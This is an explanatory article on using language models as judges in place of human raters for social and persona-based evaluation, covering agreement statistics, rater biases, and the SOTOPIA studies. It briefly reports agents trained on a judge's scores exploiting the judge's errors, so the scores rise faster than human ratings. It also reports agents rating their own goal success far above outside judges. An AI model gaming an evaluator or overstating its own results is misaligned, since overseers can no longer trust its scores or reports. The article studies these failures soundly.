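# Language models as substitutes for human raters in social-interaction and persona-based evaluation

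## What does it mean for a model to stand in for a human rater?

In research on AI evaluation, a judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to score or compare the behaviour of an AI system or a person. Developers who wanted to know whether a chatbot was kind, or convincing as a character, used to pay people to read and rate its conversations. Many now send the conversations to a model such as GPT or Claude instead. Tact and warmth can't be checked against an answer key, as a maths answer can, so the only standard is the opinion of people, who often disagree with one another. A judge's scores on such qualities are therefore useful only to the extent that they match people's ratings.

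### How a judge works

Suppose Ana, a nursing student who has just failed an exam, opens an app in which the assistant plays Coach Ray, a gruff retired sergeant. She writes that she is thinking of dropping out. Coach Ray tells her that one bad exam doesn't end a career and asks which chapter she will open tomorrow morning. Ana replies that she didn't ask for homework, but two messages later she names a chapter.

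To get a score for this conversation, a developer gives a model a prompt containing the transcript, a rubric describing what to look for (say, how well the assistant responded to the user's feelings), and a scale, perhaps 1 to 5 with a description of each step. The model returns a few sentences of reasons and a number, which a short program extracts. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the method its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They prompted GPT-4 to "act as an impartial judge", consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and explain its assessment briefly before giving a rating from 1 to 10. In a pairwise version, they gave it two answers to the same question and had it choose A, B or a tie. For maths questions, they added a reference answer.

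Pairwise comparison can detect small differences that single grades miss, and single grades are more likely to shift when the model behind the judge changes. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. When Zheng and colleagues split a two-turn conversation into separate prompts, GPT-4 sometimes failed to identify what the assistant had said earlier, so they put the whole conversation in one prompt.

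A model can also work from the same instructions as human raters. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) did this for most of their 20 datasets. In one task, raters scored from 1 to 5 how plausible it was that the last response belonged to the dialogue. For the models, the researchers added only an instruction to answer with one of the options and not explain. Asking the models to reason first, or showing them worked examples, brought no systematic improvement.

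The most obvious reason to use a model as a judge is cost. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in spring 2026 whose list prices ranged from 15 cents to 5 dollars per million tokens (word fragments) of input. At those prices, a judge can read a thousand conversations of 2,000 tokens each for between 30 cents and 10 dollars. A judge is also fast enough for a developer to rerun the whole set after every change to the chatbot.

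Repeatability is a weaker advantage than it sounds. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five judges the same set of about 500 comparisons three times. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached the same verdict all three times on every comparison, while GPT-6 Luna did so on 81%. Bavaresco and colleagues also point out that a company may retrain or retire a closed model at any time, after which nobody can repeat the measurement.

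### The 2023 starting point

The case for model judges has historically rested on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote in eight categories, one of them role-play. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs, giving about 3,000 votes. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two human raters. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong model judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with one another.

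Those figures leave out ties. With ties included, and with GPT-4's verdict counted as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random voting would give 33%. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two systems being compared, from 70% for closely matched systems to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six systems ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained as an assistant, so some of the 85% came from easy comparisons.

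### Whose persona, and whose verdict

A persona is a description of a person or character. In this kind of evaluation, the rated agent, the judge or a simulated user can have one. Coach Ray is the rated agent's persona, and a judge may have to assess whether the agent stayed in character. The developer can also give the judge a persona, for example by telling it to read the conversation as a 22-year-old student who hates taking orders. Or the developer can replace Ana with a simulated user, a second language model with her description in its prompt, which writes her messages and perhaps rates Coach Ray at the end.

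*Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) surveys this literature and mainly distinguishes role-playing, where the model is given a persona, from personalization, where the model adapts to the user's persona. It counts judges with personas as role-playing too; researchers have had them rate text as a critic, a news author or the general public. Results from one arrangement do not carry over to another, since a judge that can recognise a well-played character may be unable to predict what a particular user likes.

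The human ratings used for comparison also vary. Ana's rating of Coach Ray is first-person, because she is judging her own experience. A crowdworker who reads the transcript gives a third-person rating, as does a trained student counsellor, who applies professional criteria. These ratings could easily differ for the same conversation. Ana might give Coach Ray a 5 because she did open the book, while the crowdworker gives him a 2 for being rude and the counsellor gives him a 3 for never asking how she was coping. In that case, a model that matches one rating can't match the other two.

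In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) measured how well outsiders could predict a person's own answers. They gave GPT-4 and crowdworkers descriptions of survey respondents and asked which of two answers each respondent had chosen. GPT-4 was right on 62.3% of 300 questions and the majority of three crowdworkers on 63.3%, where random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the human outsiders, but both often failed to identify the respondents' own answers. One cause is what Dong and colleagues call persona sparsity, meaning that the description contains too little information to settle the question, as when someone has to guess a person's favourite drink from the fact that she is a doctor.

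Agreement with experts is a separate standard from agreement with non-experts. Bavaresco and colleagues found that, on graded scales, every model judge they tested correlated better with non-expert raters than with experts. They speculate that non-experts rely on surface features that models also pick up. On tasks that need specialist knowledge, Szymanski and colleagues (2025) found that model judges agreed with domain experts only about two thirds of the time. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* as a reason not to treat a judge's consistency as accuracy.

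The 2023 paper used more than one kind of human rating as its standard. The MT-Bench raters were outside readers. The Chatbot Arena votes were first-person ratings, because visitors to that website put their own question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer.

### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is simple to interpret but easy to inflate. Suppose a person and a judge each mark 100 of Coach Ray's replies as acceptable or not. Both accept 85 and both reject 5, so they agree on 90%. Of the remaining 10, each accepts five that the other rejects.

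But each of them accepted 90 replies out of 100. Two raters who handed out labels blindly at that rate would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the replies and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and so agree on 82% by luck. Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than luck would produce. The same 90% can go with very different kappas:

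| Case | Both accept | Both reject | Split | Agreement | Chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 85 | 5 | 5 each way | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| Judge accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 10, all rejected by the person | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Good and bad replies equally common | 45 | 45 | 5 each way | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

When most responses are acceptable, a judge that accepts everything will still agree with human raters most of the time. Such lopsided labels are common in social evaluation because chatbots are usually polite, so percent agreement alone can be misleading there. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, also reports kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Its judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71.

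Published gaps between percent agreement and kappa also need careful interpretation. Norman and colleagues found that judges with about 85% agreement on MT-Bench had kappas near 0.48, and they attributed the difference to chance agreement. Chance cannot explain all of it, because 85% agreement with three equally common labels would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their percentage excludes items that people called ties, while their kappa apparently includes them, and judges and people disagree most often on ties. They also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but balanced labels lower it, as the last row of the table shows.

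Unweighted kappa treats every disagreement alike, which makes little sense on a five-point scale, where 4 and 5 are closer than 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives more weight to larger disagreements. With the common squared weights, a four-point difference counts sixteen times as much as a one-point difference. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with categories, ranks or numerical scores. For the 100 replies above, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

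Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relationship, from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 to 1 (exactly in step). It ignores the level of the scores. Suppose people rate five conversations 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8 out of ten, and a judge rates them 3.5, 5.5, 6.5, 8.5 and 9.5. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though the judge is 1.5 points too high every time. Mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between the two scores, does reflect the difference and is 1.5. This leniency does no harm if the developer only wants to know which conversation went best. It matters if every conversation scoring above 6 passes, because people would pass two of the five and the judge would pass three.

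In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of them also had kappas showing that they agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other. Scores can also be close without correlating strongly. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the judge's score usually fell within one point of the human average on a five-point scale, but nearly all the scores were close to the top, so there was little variation from which to calculate a rank correlation.

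### The human ceiling

The human ceiling is the agreement that human raters reach among themselves. A kappa of 0.5 between a judge and people is poor if the ceiling is 0.8, but as good as one can ask if the ceiling is only 0.5. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge's kappa of 0.71 was just below the 0.76 between pairs of people. In Topical Chat, one of Bavaresco and colleagues' dialogue datasets, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.05 on the yes-or-no questions, against an estimated ceiling of 0.58.

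Calling agreement between humans a ceiling is slightly misleading, because a judge can exceed it. If each person votes with the majority view nine times in ten, independently of the others, two people agree 82% of the time. A judge that always gave the majority view would agree with each person 90% of the time, because it would be steadier than any single voter. This could explain why GPT-4 reached 85% agreement with humans on MT-Bench, compared with 81% between humans.

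A model judge gains an unfair advantage over human raters when researchers score it against several people's ratings merged into one. Suppose three people rate Coach Ray's empathy 2, 3 and 5. A judge that answers 3 agrees perfectly with the median, although no two of the people agree with each other. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue that the fair comparison is to hold out each person in turn and score that person against the median of the rest. On three software engineering datasets, the best judges reported in the original studies all scored below this human baseline overall. GPT-4-turbo had seemed better than human raters at judging the content of code summaries that people disagreed about, but a human rater put in the judge's place showed the same apparent advantage. Formal tests of whether a model can replace human raters also rely on holding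 people out.

The ceiling also varies from item to item. Six raters scored how well programmers' notes described their changes to the code, on a scale from 0 to 4. All six agreed on 8.5% of the notes, and on nearly half, their scores differed by two or more points. A single overall coefficient doesn't distinguish the notes that have a fairly clear answer from those that don't. The same could well be true of empathy ratings.

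### Single conversations and whole systems

Item-level agreement measures how often the judge gives a conversation the same score that people gave it. System-level agreement measures whether the judge's average scores put the chatbots in the same order as people's do. A judge can do badly on the first and well on the second, because random errors cancel out in the averages. Suppose people prefer chatbot A to chatbot B in 70% of conversations, and a judge agrees with them only 60% of the time, with its errors falling at random. The judge will pick A in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of conversations, so with enough conversations it will still rank A above B.

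Errors that lean in one direction do not cancel, and Han and Kim's study shows how much they can distort a ranking. Five language models judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems. Each comparison already had a user's vote. All five models had low agreement with users on individual comparisons, with a median kappa of 0.22. The study then compared each model's ranking of the systems with the users' ranking, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of systems and 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they reverse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each scored 0.89, reversing 2 of the 36 pairs, while GPT-6 Luna scored 0.17, reversing 15. The two larger Claude models fell in between, so a stronger model was not a safer choice. Han and Kim had predicted a median tau above 0.8 and found 0.67.

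On 16 of the 23 pairs where users had a clear preference, Luna's verdicts did not settle on that preference at any sample size Han and Kim tried, so collecting more verdicts would not have helped. Adding other judges does not guarantee agreement with users either. Han and Kim also report an analysis of 1,460 Arena votes in which, even when twelve judges unanimously chose the same answer, the user had chosen it only 60.6% of the time. Part of that gap must be noise, since each comparison has only one user's vote. With one vote, we cannot tell whether the user was unusual or the judges share a bias.

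Agreement on social qualities also depends on whether scores are compared by sample or by model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares ratings from people and LLM judges on 300 samples of model behaviour. On single samples, their scores correlated at 0.60 for guardedness and 0.14 for deference. Averaging the samples for each model raised the correlation for guardedness to 0.78, but agreement on deference remained poor. Weak agreement on single samples is acceptable for a leaderboard, but not for flagging the one conversation in which Coach Ray went too far.

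### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of deliberately similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs, and Claude-v1 for 24%. Newer models still have this bias, to varying degrees. Zarei and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of news articles and found that swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of forced choices, usually in favour of the summary next to the article. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second answer, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no position bias. Repeating a test in the same order does not reveal the bias. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 but also the strongest position bias of their 21 judges. The usual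 remedy is to run both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie.

Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of what the extra words add. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by adding reworded copies of their lists. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time. The recent evidence is mixed. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, but only 57% when all summaries were held to about the same relative length. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench, though they tried only one rubric. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most models favoured longer answers but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. Longer answers are sometimes better, and people like length too, so studies should measure how much more a judge rewards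 length than people do.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote itself, and studies conflict on whether judges show it. Arena (2026), the company that now runs the voting site, reports that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them, and that hiding the models' names barely helped. Yet Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in summaries. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that self-preference disappeared when the judge did not know whose work it was reading, although merely labelling work as the judge's own raised its score.

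Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer a partial explanation for judges' preference for their own answers. A judge that got a question wrong is often unsure which answer is right, and may vote for its own by accident. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and recounted the votes. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments. The remainder was small for most judges, but about half of Gemma 2 9B's original 43.5% remained. The control requires knowing which answer is worse, and there is no answer key for simulated social encounters such as those in SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which GPT-4 both played characters and scored them.

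## How closely did GPT-4 match people when rating simulated social encounters?

Much of the later work on model judges of social behaviour relies on a single validation study, *SOTOPIA*. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built a text environment in which language models and people play characters in everyday encounters, such as haggling over a used car or arguing about the only blanket on a camping trip. They had thousands of conversations to score, so they tested whether GPT-4 could replace human raters. GPT-4's ratings tracked human ratings fairly well on whether a character got what it wanted, less well on other qualities, and hardly at all on whether it kept its secrets.

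### Haggling over a chair

In one scenario, someone is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100, and another person is interested. The buyer's goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90. Neither can see the other's goal, and no price meets both goals.

SOTOPIA has 90 such scenarios and 40 characters, each with an occupation, a personality, values and a secret. GPT-4 wrote most of this material and the researchers corrected it by hand. They assigned five pairs of characters to each scenario, which made 450 tasks. Strangers see nothing of each other's profiles, acquaintances see a few public facts, and friends, relatives and partners see everything except secrets. The personas belong to the agents being rated, and GPT-4 had none when it acted as judge.

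The characters take turns to speak, gesture, act physically, do nothing or leave. The episode ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns, which people usually found long enough. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-70b-chat and MPT-30b-chat played the characters in every pairing. People also played the 20 tasks hardest for GPT-4, a set called SOTOPIA-hard. They held 20 conversations with each other and 40 with GPT-4, without knowing whether their partner was a person or GPT-4.

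### Seven scores per character

The scoring scheme, SOTOPIA-EVAL, gives each character seven separate scores:

| Dimension | Range | What it means for the chair buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How close he came to paying $80 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether he talked naturally and in keeping with his profile |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether he learned anything new and important |
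| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether he and the seller ended on better or worse terms |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What he gained or lost |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether he gave away a secret or a hidden intention |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether he broke a law or a social norm |

On the last two scales, good behaviour earns a 0 and lapses lose points.

Suppose the two settle on $85. The buyer pays $5 more than his target but $15 less than the asking price. On the rubric, 0 means minimal achievement of the goal and 10 means complete achievement, but raters must judge for themselves what the scores in between mean. One careful person could give the buyer a 5 and another an 8.

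### Setting up the comparison

Zhou and colleagues recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site. Of the 235 people who tried a qualification task, 43 passed. The researchers rejected people whose scores correlated poorly with the researchers' own, and later had some episodes rated again because the written reasons didn't follow the guidelines. GPT-4 was therefore compared with third-person ratings from selected readers who had learned to apply the rubric much as its designers did.

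These raters scored about 200 episodes. The appendix gives the number as 222, including 42 with at least one human player. Two people rated each episode on all seven dimensions, using 11-point scales and giving a reason for every score. The researchers say GPT-4 received the same instructions. It returned a whole-number score and a reason for each dimension, and they compared each score with the average human score.

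Agreement between the human raters was 0.503, measured with Randolph's kappa after merging the 11 points into five equal bins. This version of kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories (here 20%), however unevenly raters use them, so the score means that two raters chose the same bin about 60% of the time.

That figure is an average across seven dimensions, ranging from 0.95 for secrets to 0.16 for relationship. Agreement was highest for secrets, social rules and finances, where average scores were close to zero and two raters' scores could easily fall in the same bin. Randolph's kappa, unlike Cohen's, doesn't correct for such lopsided scores. The other four dimensions average only 0.28. Binning may partly explain the low agreement, since scores of 0 and 1 for relationship can fall into different bins. Even so, the human ratings on these four dimensions are a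 fairly unreliable standard for judging GPT-4.

### The correlations

The table shows how well GPT-4's scores correlated with people's, next to the agreement between the people themselves.

| Dimension | Model-played characters | Human-played characters | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
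| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 (not significant) | 0.37 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Secrets | 0.22 | none given | 0.95 |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one set of scores explained by a linear relationship with the other. For goal completion, the correlation was 0.71, so GPT-4's scores explain about half of the variance in people's scores. They explain 20% for believability and 5% for secrets.

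Some of the unexplained half must be noise in the human scores, since each is an average of only two ratings. If two raters' scores correlated at 0.6, for example, even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with their average at only about 0.87. Zhou and colleagues report agreement between people as kappa but agreement between people and GPT-4 as correlation. The two measures can't be compared, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-4 agreed with people as well as they agreed with each other. *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) nevertheless describes the study as showing that GPT-4 had a higher correlation than human evaluations.

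Zhou and colleagues summarize the result more simply on their conference poster, writing that GPT-4 "aligns with humans' judgement 74% of the time" when it rates models. In the paper, 74% is the share of GPT-4's scores that fell within one standard deviation of the human score. This is a loose standard. If the standard deviation were 2.5 points, GPT-4 could give the chair buyer an 8 where people gave him a 6 and still count as aligned.

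On goal completion, Llama 2's ratings had a correlation of only 0.24 with human ratings, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4. A more detailed rubric, which spelled out what each part of a scale meant, didn't help GPT-4. Its correlation on goal completion didn't change, and its correlation on social rules fell from 0.33 to −0.59.

### Is GPT-4 worse at judging people?

Zhou and colleagues write that the correlations drop significantly for human-played characters on every dimension except goal completion, but in their table the correlation for social rules rises from 0.33 to 0.42. The table has no secrets correlation for human players, probably because GPT-4 scored them all 0 and a correlation needs some variation. Human raters did see leaks, and gave an average secrets score of −0.50 when humans played each other.

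The human-played sample is also small. The 222 episodes contain 444 characters, of whom people played between 42 and 84. If they played 60, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.42 runs from about 0.19 to 0.61. Fisher's transformation, a standard test for comparing two correlations, suggests that only the drop for finances, from 0.62 to 0.34, is too large to be chance. The drops for relationship, believability and knowledge could be sampling error, and so could the two rises.

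Task difficulty is also a confound. People played only the hardest tasks, while the model-played episodes came from the whole set, so difficulty could account for part of any difference in how well GPT-4 judged the two groups. People also wrote less, averaging 16.8 words per turn compared with GPT-4's 45.5, and a judge may find it harder to score someone who leaves more unsaid. The study supports using GPT-4 to score goal completion for both people and models, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 judges people worse than it judges models.

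### Leniency

When GPT-4 disagreed with people, it usually gave the higher score. Each cell below shows two averages from the paper, GPT-4's first and the human raters' second.

| Character played by | Goal completion | Believability | Knowledge | Social rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.62 / 7.30 | 9.28 / 7.63 | 3.73 / 3.11 | −0.07 / −0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.45 / 5.19 | 9.15 / 6.80 | 3.40 / 2.45 | −0.08 / −0.59 |
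| Llama-2-70b-chat | 5.38 / 4.27 | 8.10 / 4.28 | 3.11 / 1.78 | −0.11 / −0.67 |

The gaps between GPT-4's scores and people's are approximate, because GPT-4 scored all the conversations and people scored a sample that left out MPT, but they are still too large to ignore. People gave Llama 2's characters 4.28 out of 10 for believability, while GPT-4 gave them 8.10. GPT-4 and people gave about the same relationship scores.

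Subtracting a constant from GPT-4's scores would not make them match people's, because on SOTOPIA-hard GPT-4 was stricter than people about some goals. It gave the characters it played 4.85, compared with 5.25 from people, and gave their human opponents 5.95, compared with 6.53. The choice of rater also affected one of the paper's findings. By GPT-4's scores, humans achieved their goals significantly better than GPT-4 did, whether they played against GPT-4 or each other, but by the human raters' scores, the difference was significant only for humans who played against GPT-4.

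Almost everyone scores close to 0 on secrets and social rules, so correlations on these scales depend on the few episodes where something went wrong. GPT-4 penalised those episodes less than people did, and people's average deductions for social rules were five to seven times as large as GPT-4's. The instructions may explain part of this gap. The crowdworkers saw worked examples, including one in which a character loses points for continuing to bargain after a generous offer. The prompt for GPT-4, as printed in the appendix, has no such examples and mentions only "moral rules or laws". A person might therefore deduct a point or two from a buyer who kept bargaining after being offered free delivery, while GPT-4 might deduct none.

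Newer judges have the same trouble with the social rules scale. In *E2SIM* (2026), which simulates characters over 60 days, an adapted version of the SOTOPIA evaluator gave exactly 0.00 in all five conditions. In *SocialGym* (2026), where models play social games against each other, Qwen3.8-27B gave 0 almost everywhere because deception within a game didn't count as a violation. Identical scores can't distinguish agents or show whether the judge would notice a real violation.

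### GPT-4 judging its own characters

GPT-4's average scores exceeded people's by less for its own characters than for those played by GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. GPT-4 could easily have favoured itself, since it wrote most of the scenarios, played the best-scoring characters and graded the results, but favouritism should have produced the opposite pattern. On goal completion, GPT-4 scored its own characters 0.32 points higher than people did, compared with 1.26 for GPT-3.5's and 1.11 for Llama 2's. On believability, the gaps were 1.65, 2.35 and 3.82.

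GPT-4 rated the weaker systems most generously, so its scores differed less between systems than people's did. On goal completion, people rated GPT-4 3.03 points above Llama 2, while GPT-4 rated itself only 2.24 points above. People and GPT-4 ranked the three systems in the same order. These figures show no sign of self-preference, but they don't rule it out, because a character that people already rate highly has less room for an inflated score.

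*AgentSense* (Mou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges favour their own model family, but on thin evidence. The study built 1,225 scenarios from film and television scripts and had three models judge whether each character had achieved its goals. GPT-4o credited GPT-4o agents with 88.47% of their goals and Qwen2.5-14B agents with 88.43%. Qwen2.5-72B rated the Qwen2.5-14B agents higher, at 89.83% compared with 89.00% for GPT-4o. Both differences are less than one percentage point.

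The same judges' ratings differed far more for weak agents. For Llama-2-13b, GPT-4o rated 17% of goals as achieved, Qwen2.5-72B rated 30% and Llama-3-70B rated 72%. For GPT-4o agents, all three gave between 81% and 89%. An average or a majority vote hides how much a weak agent's result depends on the choice of judges. Mou and colleagues had people check 584 goals from 100 simulated scenarios and used those labels to choose the three judges. They also had the agents rate their own success. Llama-2-7b rated 83% of its goals as achieved, compared with 56% by the judges' majority vote.

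### Newer judges against people

The 2023 validation covered only the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but later papers have cited it to support using other models. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) cites it to justify using GPT-4o as a judge. The paper also tries Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, and acknowledges that nobody had validated either against people in SOTOPIA. All three judges rated the paper's own method above the alternative, but they could share the same bias.

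Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, compared GPT-4o with human raters. They tested three agents trained in different ways, one of them from an earlier project, SOTOPIA-π. Four internal annotators first agreed on scores for five practice conversations. Two of them then rated goal completion in each of 28 conversations per agent, without knowing which agent was which.

| Agent | GPT-4o's average | People's average | Correlation |
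|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 0.67 |
| Goal-RL | 7.21 | 5.80 | 0.75 |
| Sotopia-RL | 7.81 | 5.89 | 0.87 |

The lowest correlation, 0.67, is slightly below the 0.71 that GPT-4 reached on model-played characters in 2023, and the other two are above it. With 28 conversations, though, the difference between 0.67 and 0.87 could be chance. GPT-4o's average scores were still 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than people's. Part of that gap may come from comparing different conversations, because GPT-4o's averages are identical to those for the full test set. Replacing GPT-4o would not have removed the gap. Yu and colleagues also scored the Sotopia-RL agent with GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, and all five judges' averages were between 7.35 and 8.25, well above the human average of 5.89.

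In a separate check, Yu and colleagues measured how closely human raters agreed with each other, a benchmark the 2023 study lacked. Four people and GPT-4o scored how much each remark in 20 conversations had contributed to the outcome. The people's scores correlated with each other at 0.82 on average, and GPT-4o's correlated with theirs at 0.71. GPT-4o agreed well with people, but less than they agreed with each other, even though the researchers had refined its prompt using earlier human annotations.

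Goel and Zhu linked 40 SOTOPIA episodes into a chain, so that the same two characters met repeatedly and remembered earlier meetings. Reading the results, they noticed that GPT-4 overrated believability, mostly late in the chain, when the context had grown long. They suggest that the original study missed the problem because its episodes were short. But the 2023 averages already show GPT-4 overrating believability by up to 3.8 points, so length can't be the whole cause.

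Their remedy was a checklist of eight specific failures, such as repeating a sentence, taking on the other character's personality, or stating a private goal word for word. GPT-4 marks each item as a pass or a fail, and each fail takes 5 points off the believability score. One person reviewed 50 of GPT-4's passes and 50 of its fails for each item, and agreed with 78% to 90% of them, depending on the item. Because the reviewed verdicts were evenly split between passes and fails, these figures convert to kappas of 0.56 to 0.80.

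Narrow questions like these seem easier to answer than "how believable was this character?", although the check didn't compare the two directly. Errors also change a character's score a lot because the penalty is large. When GPT-4 failed characters for an abrupt or irrelevant opening, the reviewer disagreed in 17 of 50 cases, so about a third of those characters wrongly lost 5 points.

Two studies from 2026 report that, on related tasks, models agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with each other. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) compares OpenAI's o4-mini with five annotators. The rank correlations were 0.55 for consistency and 0.59 for collaborativeness, about the same as those between the annotators. This makes o4-mini a fair substitute for one annotator, though a single annotator's ratings of these qualities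 are imprecise.

In *Sentipolis* (2026), a simulation of characters with changing emotions, graduate-level linguists rated a subset of the results with the same rubric as the model judge. Krippendorff's alpha for believability was 0.81 between people and 0.73 between people and the judge. The paper's overall figure for people and the judge is 0.825, higher than for any single dimension. Pooling the dimensions probably inflates it. If one dimension usually scores 8 and another 3, a judge that reproduces this pattern will appear to agree with people even if its scores don't separate good conversations from bad ones. The judge also gave so many top marks on one dimension that it lowered agreement there.

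Some researchers have compared model ratings with objective outcomes instead of human ratings. In *SocialGym*, Qwen3.8-27B scored 4,588 episodes on the seven SOTOPIA dimensions. In the competitive games, the player with the better result also had the higher overall score in 92.5% of pairs. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the judge could see from the transcript who had won. It also doesn't show whether people would have found the winner believable or pleasant to deal with. Similarly, in the chair sale, a program could check the final price but not whether the seller would want to do business with the buyer again.

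*SocialArena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) found that current models still diverge substantially from human judgments of social intelligence, so it ranks 15 models by human votes. Trained annotators compared two anonymous replies by the same character, and at least three people voted on each pair. The researchers spent $132,400 on recruiting and training annotators and collecting 17,676 votes, or about $7.50 per vote.

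## Do the scores still track people once agents are trained on them?

At more than $7 a vote, human ratings cost too much for training, which takes thousands of scored conversations. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most researchers who train social agents use a judge's scores instead. Training is a harder test of a judge than evaluation because it pushes the agent towards whatever raises the score, including the judge's mistakes. In two SOTOPIA studies that also collected human ratings, those ratings improved only about half as much as the judge's scores. In a third study, on predicting human dialogue, the judge's scores rose while the model got worse.

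### How SOTOPIA-π works

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4's scores to train Mistral-7B, a small open model, in the SOTOPIA environment. GPT-4 first wrote new tasks from short prompts. For example, it turned "travel without food" into a scenario in which two friends on a remote road realise they have packed nothing to eat, and one wants to press on while the other wants to find a town. Each round of training used 100 such tasks, with ten pairs of characters per task. None of the tasks were in the test set, and nobody filtered out weak ones by hand.

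The conversations came from two sources. In behaviour cloning, GPT-4 played both characters and Mistral learned to imitate it. In self-reinforcement, the model being trained played both characters and learned from its own best conversations.

GPT-4 then scored each character's goal completion, ignoring the other six SOTOPIA dimensions. For training, the researchers used these scores only to select conversations for the model to imitate. For self-reinforcement, they kept the top 20% of conversations on each task. For cloning, they kept each character's two best performances on a task, plus others that passed a threshold based on average scores. They then fine-tuned Mistral on the selected conversations, training it to produce the character's next action at each turn from the scenario and the conversation so far.

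### What GPT-4 and people made of the trained agent

The researchers tested each agent in 28 conversations on SOTOPIA's hard tasks, always with GPT-3.5 as the partner. Two people rated each conversation, without knowing which character the tested agent had played. The table shows the average goal completion scores.

| Agent | GPT-4's score | People's score | Overestimate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
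| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

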